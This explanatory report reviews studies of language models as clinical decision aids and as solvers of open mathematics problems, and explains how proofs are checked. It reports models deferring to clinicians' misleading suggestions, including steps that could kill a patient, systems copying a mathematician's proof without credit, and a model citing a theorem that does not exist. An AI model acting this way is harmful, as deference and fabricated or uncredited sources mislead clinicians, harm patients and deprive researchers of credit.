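Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. They planted 91 errors in 40 invented hospital cases, typically with 13 medication orders each, and asked six pharmacists in Singapore to find them with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The pharmacists found 61% of the errors with the model and 46% without it, and the model alone found 51%. With so few pharmacists, differences this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Liu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing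 that pharmacists and the model together did significantly better.

With the model, pharmacists found two-thirds of the errors that could have caused serious harm, about 1.5 times as many as they found alone. But they found only 43% of the dosing errors, compared with 52% alone. This is a bad sign for anyone relying on quick checks, because a dose is one of the easiest things to look up. Ong and colleagues point out that the model may not have learned current dosing guidelines. If it didn't flag a wrong dose, some pharmacists may have assumed the dose was correct.

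### What the model leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured both types of error on 100 cases based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The team compared these ratings with the advice of 20 notable language models and four medical AI tools that search the literature.

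One patient with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Guidelines advise stopping after such a reaction, and a specialist who knew this would probably catch Gemini's mistake within a minute.

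Mistakes like Gemini's were less common than omissions. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could lead to severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was safer than none. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it, which probably inflated the share of omissions. But *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in six models. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 0.09 for harm from bad advice on the benchmark's scale and 1.13 for harm from missing advice.

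Omissions weaken the argument that drug answers are quick to check. A doctor who reads five sensible recommendations can confirm each in a few minutes and still not know that a sixth is missing. To find out, the doctor has to work through the case independently, which takes about as long as it would have without the model.

Better questions can reduce omissions. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 people with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer behind the nose. For treatment decisions, the models scored between 32 and 94 out of 100, and GPT-5.1 scored highest. Vague requests made every model's decisions worse. Detailed checklists improved the decisions, but the models then made more claims that the record did not support and followed safety rules less well.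 Oncologists who already know what to ask are best able to write such checklists, but they also have the least need for them.

In many hospitals, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists make these treatment decisions together at regular meetings called cancer boards. Zhang and colleagues scored the models against criteria drawn from patients' records, not a board's decisions. A score of 94 therefore doesn't mean that a model is as good as a board, or that a board would catch the model's remaining errors.

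### Good advice that clinicians ignore

A clinician can also reject correct advice. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American generalists each handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. They wrote better plans when they could use AI, but still scored below many of the models working alone. The chat logs show that they often left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 had made. Those who consulted a model sent it fewer than two messages per case on average.

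If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the model's or their own, so the physicians must have thought of useful things that the model missed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised trial of treatment decisions, which also found that physicians scored higher with a model (GPT-4), though they took longer and did not clearly beat the model alone.

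*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' record system with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and do much of the work of doctors there. The model processed the notes as the officer typed them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Red marked what the model classed as a critical problem, such as a dangerous prescription.

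Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of these (716 minus 195) the officer had ignored some or all of the advice. In the formula from earlier in this report, the problem was more a low s, the chance that a good suggestion passes the check, than a high f, the chance that a bad one does.

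Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of those whose officer had the model and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the result is compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a modest benefit.

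The officers with the model did write better treatment plans. According to Normand and colleagues, an earlier study of 39,849 visits at the same company's clinics found that clinicians with the model made 13% fewer treatment errors. The evidence that models improve what clinicians write is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they help patients recover. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so proving a benefit to health takes very large trials, as it did for baricitinib.

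### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Researchers measure automation bias directly by giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of this kind with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's advice unchanged, while the others received advice with planted errors in three of the six cases.

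Physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. That difference is averaged over all six cases, including three in which both groups were given good advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the planted errors lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points, even though NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial tested diagnosis. A wrong drug may be easier to spot because a pharmacist can look it up, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis will often then choose the wrong drug.

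Showing the evidence behind a model's answer can make physicians more likely to accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, many of them about treatment, before and after seeing Llama-4 Scout's answer with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

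The team then looked at cases in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. When the physicians thought that none of the citations supported the model's answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in only 2 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they abandoned it in 15 of 23. The numbers are small, and because the citations were not assigned at random, the 23 cases may have been more confusing. Still, these physicians had looked at the source and judged whether it supported the answer, as advocates of quick checking recommend, and this often led them to the wrong conclusion.

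Warning physicians that a model may be wrong seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a colour-coded rating of each answer, based on the average of three other models' scores. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the rating can only help if the other models don't share the mistake. People planted the errors in this trial, and mistakes that a model makes by itself may be more likely to fool other models.

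### How a clinician's opinion changes the model's answer

Doctors who ask for a second opinion often mention the first one. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a model's answer. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, with the versions differing in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They instructed it to do its own analysis both times.

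After seeing an expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain was copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. After seeing a misleading list without the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often. This effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

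The misleading lists also contained next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, which expert clinicians had graded by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could have led to a patient's death. Gemini 3 Pro, on its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues cut the average for these most dangerous suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3% by keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 repeated runs. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

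These simulated chats covered diagnosis and the steps that follow it, not prescribing alone, but they matter for any second opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor and a model each have an 80% chance of being right about whether a drug is safe for a patient. If they judge independently, they agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. Now suppose the doctor gives an opinion first, and the model then agrees with 90% of the doctor's right answers and half of the wrong ones. They now agree 82% of the time but are right in only 88% of those cases, so agreement would reassure the doctor more often even though it is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

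A doctor can avoid some of this by describing the patient and asking for the model's answer before giving an opinion. But a patient's record is full of other doctors' opinions. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false statement to medical exam questions that models had answered correctly. Across 11 model set-ups, 51.5% of the right answers became wrong. The figure was 69.5% when the false statement seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a hospital discharge note. It was 18.7% when the question included a true statement supporting the right answer as well as false ones supporting every wrong option. Exam questions are simpler than real cases, but mistakes in discharge notes are common, and a model that relies on one will repeat it to the next doctor as if it were an independent opinion.

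The same reasoning supports using a second model from a different company. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different developers gave better advice than a model reviewing its own work, as long as a strong model did the final review. Hsu hoped for this benefit when he used several models to check his physics.

### From lay users to specialists

The largest gap in accuracy between a model and the people using it comes from an Oxford study of members of the public. Models working alone identified the medical condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A model's good score on its own can therefore be a very poor predictor of how well a person will do with it, because the person has to mention the right symptoms and then recognise the right answer among several.

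Specialists should do much better at both. A cardiologist knows which details of a heart patient's history matter and can tell a likely diagnosis from an unlikely one. The Oxford study also didn't ask anyone to choose a drug. For these reasons, its results don't show that specialists fail to use most of the knowledge in a model, though the generalists in the study by Wu and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem.

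Expertise doesn't remove automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and their error rate was high, with 12 of the last 40 wrong. A tool that is wrong less often might do less damage overall, but its users would have less reason to stay alert.

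Some evidence from specialists is more reassuring. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical system from Google, in which general cardiologists said that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details). Cardiologists supervising the system usually caught these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when a cardiologist asked about them. However, the 6.5% includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, so it may leave out the most convincing ones.

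Doctors in real clinics may also copy less from models than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the appointment with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the model's assessments, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had hardly read those assessments.

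## How often do language models solve open problems in mathematics?

Researchers who test a model on prescribing usually choose the cases in advance and mark every answer, so they can report how often it was wrong. News reports about AI in mathematics usually describe a problem that a model solved and omit the ones it failed to solve. Several groups have now counted the failures as well. The success rates they report range from under 1% to 90%, mostly because they chose very different problems.

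### Why announced successes do not give a success rate

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, gives four reasons why the public evidence is hard to interpret. The most basic is that people announce successes but not failures. A company that announces ten solved problems has an extraordinary model if it tried 20, but if it tried 2,000, a mathematician with one particular problem in mind should expect little from the model. Companies also often leave out how many attempts they made and what the computing cost, how much mathematicians helped, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

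OpenAI's announcement of August 2026 shows how hard it can be to work out a success rate or a cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results as "a selection". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. He understood the cost to be just under $2,000 per problem, while Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* gives about $2,000 for all ten. The two accounts differ by a factor of up to ten, even without counting failed attempts.

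Language models' proofs overlap with the literature to varying degrees. At one extreme, a model repeats a published proof, a possibility people overlooked in a much-criticised announcement about Erdős problems in October 2025. At the other, it combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do.

### A fixed list of 68 conjectures

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that avoids most of these difficulties. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he thought hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution a human could publish in a high-level journal.

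Five models attempted each conjecture once, with no human help or internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to prove or disprove it in Lean, so the team did not need referees. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Because Astra solved only two, its true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

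One of the two, problem 74, concerns colouring a network of points so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if two were almost enough for every finite piece of it. Astra proved that three colours are enough for the whole network if its finite pieces come close enough to needing only two.

The expected cost of a solution is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

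$300 ÷ (2/68) ≈ $10,000

The actual cost was higher because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the team metered its spending at an older model's rates, which were about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The same run also disproved problem 1 for $405, but the team left that solution out of the score because it was over budget. Including it and all the spending, the total is three solutions for about $37,000, or roughly $12,000 each.

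The earlier formula for the value of a suggestion included only an expert's hours. By that measure, a mathematician with a formal check breaks even at one good proof in 2,850, so a success rate of 3% is more than enough. But few mathematicians could afford $10,000 in computing for each solution, and they would also have to spend time understanding the proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. These attempts were less systematic, and the team does not treat their results as a benchmark score.

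| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. Only problems 548 and 571 were new compared with the first run, so the extra spending came to roughly $90,000 to $100,000 for each of them. Part of that money went on solving the same problems again, which helps measure how much success depends on luck but doesn't produce new mathematics.

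The repeated attempts also show that the average success rate is a poor guide to any one problem. About 7% of all completed attempts succeeded, but Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would almost never happen if every attempt had a 7% chance. Astra reliably solved two of the conjectures, sometimes solved three others, and made no visible progress on most of the rest. If a model has already failed to solve a problem three or four times, another attempt is therefore much less likely to succeed than the average attempt.

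Problem 1 is the most striking of the five. Erdős posed it in 1931, and it concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two have this property, and the largest of the first n is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists, however small.

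The test may understate what models can do. A model can find a correct argument but spend its whole budget before it finishes translating the argument into Lean, especially if Mathlib lacks the standard results it needs. The offline library the models could consult also had papers only up to 2022.

### Larger lists of open problems

In October 2026, OpenAI published results from another unreleased model and this time said roughly how many problems the model had attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems and the papers fall into 372 groups, equal to 9% of that number. However, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 groups, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Another 27% of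 the groups cover special cases. About 156 results, or 4% of the problems attempted, came with a complete Lean proof, though some of these may cover only special cases. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

These rates are far below the 45% that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The problems may have been harder this time, or the model may have had less computing available. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each claimed full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, a range that includes the $10,000 from the Erdős test.

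OpenAI seems to have given the model little help. The company says most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check this for the rest.

In an earlier study, reported in January 2026, a Google DeepMind team ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and settled 13. That total overstates how many open problems Gemini solved, because eight of the 13 already had published solutions, which Gemini found. The other five, 0.7% of the list, had apparently new solutions, though an earlier proof in an obscure journal is easy to miss.

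The eight solutions found in the literature were still useful, since a mathematician might otherwise have spent months on a problem solved decades ago. But finding an existing proof is a different skill from inventing one, a distinction that Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also make in *From Solvers to Research*, their survey of AI in formal mathematics. The DeepMind team concluded that the problems it settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

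Counting formal statements instead of problems can distort a rate. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were Lean statements from seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. The agent had unambiguously settled four of the seven, and two were still open.

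### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on problems from unpublished research. For the first, informal batch in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems online, gave anyone a week to try them and did not grade the answers. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that models solved at least six, but that some answers were nearly impossible to check. It was also sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the models.

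*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own work that they had already solved, with proofs of at most eight pages that nobody had published or posted online. The problems were therefore not open in the usual sense, since someone already knew a fairly short proof for each. Contributors also promised not to discuss the problems with AI systems, except in a controlled trial that kept no data.

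In that trial, several models had up to 30 minutes for each candidate problem. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper that almost contained the answer. These models solved none of the ten remaining problems. The screening made the test harder than a random sample of research questions, but every problem was guaranteed to have a short proof, so the test was still easier than most open problems.

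The organisers ran four systems themselves, for up to 24 hours and with no human input. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call models many times to develop and check an answer. Thirty experts then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a rejection. The top two ratings counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee trusted a competent mathematician to fix it without further review.

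For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that passed. This overstates what a mathematician could expect from a single system. Altogether, 17 of the 39 solutions passed.

The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems. The results in the lower half of the table come from First Proof (2026) and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

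| System | Batch | Correct out of 10 | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | June | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot | June | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | June | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil | October | 9 | $1,888 | $210 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 | $36 | $5 |
| MerLean | October | 4 | – | – |
| Siege | October | 3 | – | – |
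| Humanize | October | 0 | about $2,000 | – |

In June, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems and solved six. Errors at OpenAI's end stopped it from answering the tenth. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four of the same nine. A harness can therefore improve on its underlying model, but at a high cost. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra and cost about $1,850 more, or over $900 for each additional answer. Astra alone would be better value for a mathematician with many small questions, while ProofCouncil would suit one who badly needs a particular lemma.

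The October test also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, and a system that submitted nothing scored zero. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Its success rate was 30% by the usual measure, which counts all ten problems, and 60% on the problems it answered. The second figure might be more useful to a mathematician who has to read every answer, because refusals take no time to read.

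Even correct solutions sometimes failed to credit earlier work properly. In June, the geometer Richard Schwartz contributed a problem related to his published theorem about Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof without properly crediting him, and one of them followed the proof line by line and kept his labels. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

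### Why the batches cannot be pooled

The three batches were run too differently for their combined total, 23 of 30 research problems solved, to be a meaningful success rate for AI. Mathematicians could help with the first batch, which had no official grades, while the other two allowed no help and used expert referees. A problem counted as solved if any system succeeded, and the number and quality of the systems changed with each batch.

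The maximum length of the human proof also rose, from five pages to eight and then to 12 (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The organisers screened the first two batches with different models, so a problem that passed in February might not have passed in April. Grading changed from four verdicts in June to a correctness score between −1 and 1 in October, with 0.5 or more counting as correct.

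ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered five of ten problems correctly and Astra answered seven of ten, but this difference alone is weak evidence that Astra is better. If both had a 60% chance of solving each problem, their scores on separate sets of ten would differ by two or more about half the time. Astra is probably better, since it solved two of the Erdős conjectures and GPT-5.5 solved none, but two sets of ten problems are too small to measure by how much.

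### What mathematicians report in their papers

In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) studied ordinary research instead of tests. They collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026, and used a model to find where authors had described their use of AI. In 1,712 papers, AI had made a substantive contribution, such as helping to construct a proof, rather than only editing the text or writing code. The share of such papers rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August.

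A tenfold rise in under six months is too large to dismiss, although some of it may reflect authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. The true level is probably higher than 14%, since the survey can't detect undisclosed use.

The 1,712 papers contained 717 records of named open problems. The model labelled 510 of these, or 71%, as fully resolved, based on the authors' statements. This is not a success rate either, because mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem on which they and a model made no progress, so most failures never entered the sample. Jin and colleagues also stress that nobody independently checked the 510 claims.

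Some of the records look doubtful even before anyone checks a proof. The 50 oldest "resolved" problems include the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which mathematicians proved decades ago. The papers behind those two records were probably translating known proofs into a formal language. The list also records the sum-product conjecture of Erdős and Szemerédi as disproved twice, in May and in July. The July record concerns real numbers, and Bloom still listed the conjecture for whole numbers as open in August. The survey is therefore good evidence that mathematicians increasingly use models on open problems, but weak evidence of how many problems models have settled.

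### Which problems yield most often?

The tests that counted failures give very different rates, depending on the problems.

| Problems attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 700 listed as open (Google DeepMind, January 2026) | 5 apparently new solutions | 0.7% |
| 353 formal Erdős statements (May 2026) | 9 | 2.5% |
| 68 hard Erdős conjectures (September 2026) | 2 | 3% |
| About 4,000 open problems (OpenAI, October 2026) | About 234 claimed in full | 6% |
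| 492 conjectures about number sequences (May 2026) | 44 | 9% |
| 10 unpublished problems with short proofs (First Proof, October 2026) | 9, by the best system | 90% |

The models and budgets differ, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide to difficulty. The large gap before the last row is more informative. Models do much better when somebody has already found a short proof. Mathematicians spend much of their day on similar questions, such as a lemma that ought to be true and should take a few pages to prove. The 90% is more relevant to this work than the 3%, even though the 3% concerns more famous problems.

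The conjectures about number sequences came from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider their mathematical significance uncertain. A problem is also easier for AI to solve if mathematicians have paid it little attention. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. He names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers.

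A problem is also easier for a model when it resembles earlier work. Schwartz had worked on his original theorem on and off for about four years, and he thought that someone who did not know his proof might need years to solve the new problem. All three systems that solved the new problem followed his paper.

Models can also do well when the obvious guess is false. One June problem was whether a certain space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point. The mathematicians who posed it had spent two or three hours trying to prove something similar before they looked for a counterexample and found one at once. All four systems found counterexamples, including Momus, which solved no other problem. But most successes are proofs. Counterexamples make up 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, and 181 of the 510 resolved records in the survey are disproofs.

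The time people spent on a problem is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the research behind their June problem, and two systems gave essentially flawless solutions. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time on his problem for about two weeks, and no system made substantial progress. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported proof of Guth's result cited one of his earlier papers for a theorem nearly identical to the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

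Fields also differ, at least in how much mathematicians use AI. Jin and colleagues found substantive use in 13% of papers in metric geometry and 12% in combinatorics, but only about 2% in partial differential equations and numerical analysis. These differences could reflect where models succeed, or just where mathematicians are more willing to try them and report doing so.

Of the drugs that enter formal cell and animal tests, 8.5% eventually reach the market, which is close to the rates at which language models solve open problems. That figure covers drugs from all sources, most of which people chose without a language model. Four of Co-Scientist's eight tested candidates were active against leukaemia cells, but this is a less fair comparison because oncologists had selected most of those candidates and none has yet been shown to help patients.

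### Solving a problem and finding one

In all of these tests, somebody gave the model a precise question, but in research, choosing the question is often harder than answering it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas "is often much more difficult than proving them". A mathematician developing a theory may try a dozen versions of a definition before finding one that makes the proofs work, and no list of open problems includes that version in advance.

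How much a high success rate helps an expert depends on how much of the work is proving statements. Suppose, as an invented example, a mathematician spends 70% of a project finding the right statement and 30% proving it. A model that proved every statement instantly would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast. The benefit would be greater if quick proofs also helped the mathematician discard bad statements sooner. Pixton uses models in a similar way when he asks for a simple counterexample.

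Finding a problem worth solving is easier in medicine than in mathematics. An oncologist already knows that leukaemia is worth treating, though choosing which patients or which mechanism to study still takes judgement. A model that answers the questions it is given therefore meets more of an oncologist's needs than a mathematician's, provided its answers are right.

Mathematicians use models to find questions, but much less often than to answer them. Of the 1,712 papers with substantive AI use, 1,225 involved constructing proofs and 146 involved formulating problems. Good new questions are also hard to grade, because their value may become clear only after years of work. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether models can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, so First Proof measures only proofs.

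## How is an AI-written proof checked, and how long does it take?

A success rate in mathematics means little unless someone can tell which proofs are correct. A short calculation is enough to check some answers, but for others, experts have to read the argument or someone has to translate it into a formal language that a computer can check. Checking can take anywhere from a few minutes to more than a decade.

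### Direct calculation

Checking the July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes two calculations. The easier one confirms that several points have the same output, so the map has no inverse.

The longer calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. A reader differentiates each of the three output formulas with respect to x, y and z, arranges the nine results in a square and works out its determinant. At the point (1, 1, 0), for example, the nine derivatives are

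| | by x | by y | by z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 13 | 41 | 8 |
| Second output | 30 | 52 | 12 |
| Third output | −4 | −3 | −1 |

and the determinant is 13 × (−16) − 41 × 18 + 8 × 118, which is −2.

One point isn't enough, because the determinant has to be the same at every point. The reader therefore has to keep x, y and z as letters. The determinant is then a polynomial of degree at most 14, which could have up to 680 coefficients, and all of them except the constant must cancel. Setting y = 0 shows the cancellation on a small scale, since the determinant becomes

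(18x²z − 18x⁴z²) + (18x⁴z² − 18x²z − 2) = −2

The full expansion might take an hour or two by hand, with many chances for error, but ordinary algebra software does it almost instantly. The checker doesn't need to know how the map was found or trust the model that helped find it.

### Expert reading

Other counterexamples are much harder to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, and Erdős found other grids that give slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement gives many more, meaning that for any fixed positive δ, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

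An internal OpenAI model disproved this unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points could disprove it. The disproof had to prove that ever larger arrangements all have enough pairs of points one unit apart, so the only way to check it was to follow the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

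Most proofs get far less attention than that. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects evidence on how proofs have come to be accepted since the seventeenth century. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who drafted the essay with help from Claude, but the historical cases are well known. The mathematician Nathanson wrote that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Editors of leading journals said in interviews that they judge a paper's importance before its correctness, and that checking correctness is slow and doesn't guarantee that a proof is right.

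Even experts who are willing to check a proof can fail to finish. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof had some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were only 99% certain of it. Hales had meanwhile started a project in 2003 to formalise the proof, which took until 2014.

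Readers also tend to check work less carefully when they trust the author. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong, and concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. A model has no such reputation, so its readers have more reason to check every line, as Pixton found. This slows expert reading at a time when models are producing more to read.

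### A short proof in Lean

With a formal proof, a computer does most of the checking. Leonardo de Moura created the proof assistant Lean in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it. The encyclopedia entry *Lean (proof assistant)* includes a simple Lean proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

| Line of Lean | What it does |
|---|---|
| `theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) :` | Names the theorem and lets p and q be any two statements |
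| `p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by` | States that "p and q" implies "q and p", and announces a proof |
| `intro h` | Assumes "p and q" and names this assumption h |
| `apply And.intro` | Splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and then p |
| `· exact h.right` | Proves q, using the right half of h |
| `· exact h.left` | Proves p, using the left half of h |

The first two lines are the statement and the other four are the proof. Lean would reject the proof if the last two lines were swapped, because the left half of h proves p, and the goal at that point is q.

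The four lines of proof are instructions that Lean follows to build a more basic object, here a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns them in the opposite order. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each part of this object obeys Lean's rules. The single command `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically, could replace all four lines, and the kernel would check the result in the same way. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass a check by this small trusted component. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the instructions, and however confident the writer sounded.

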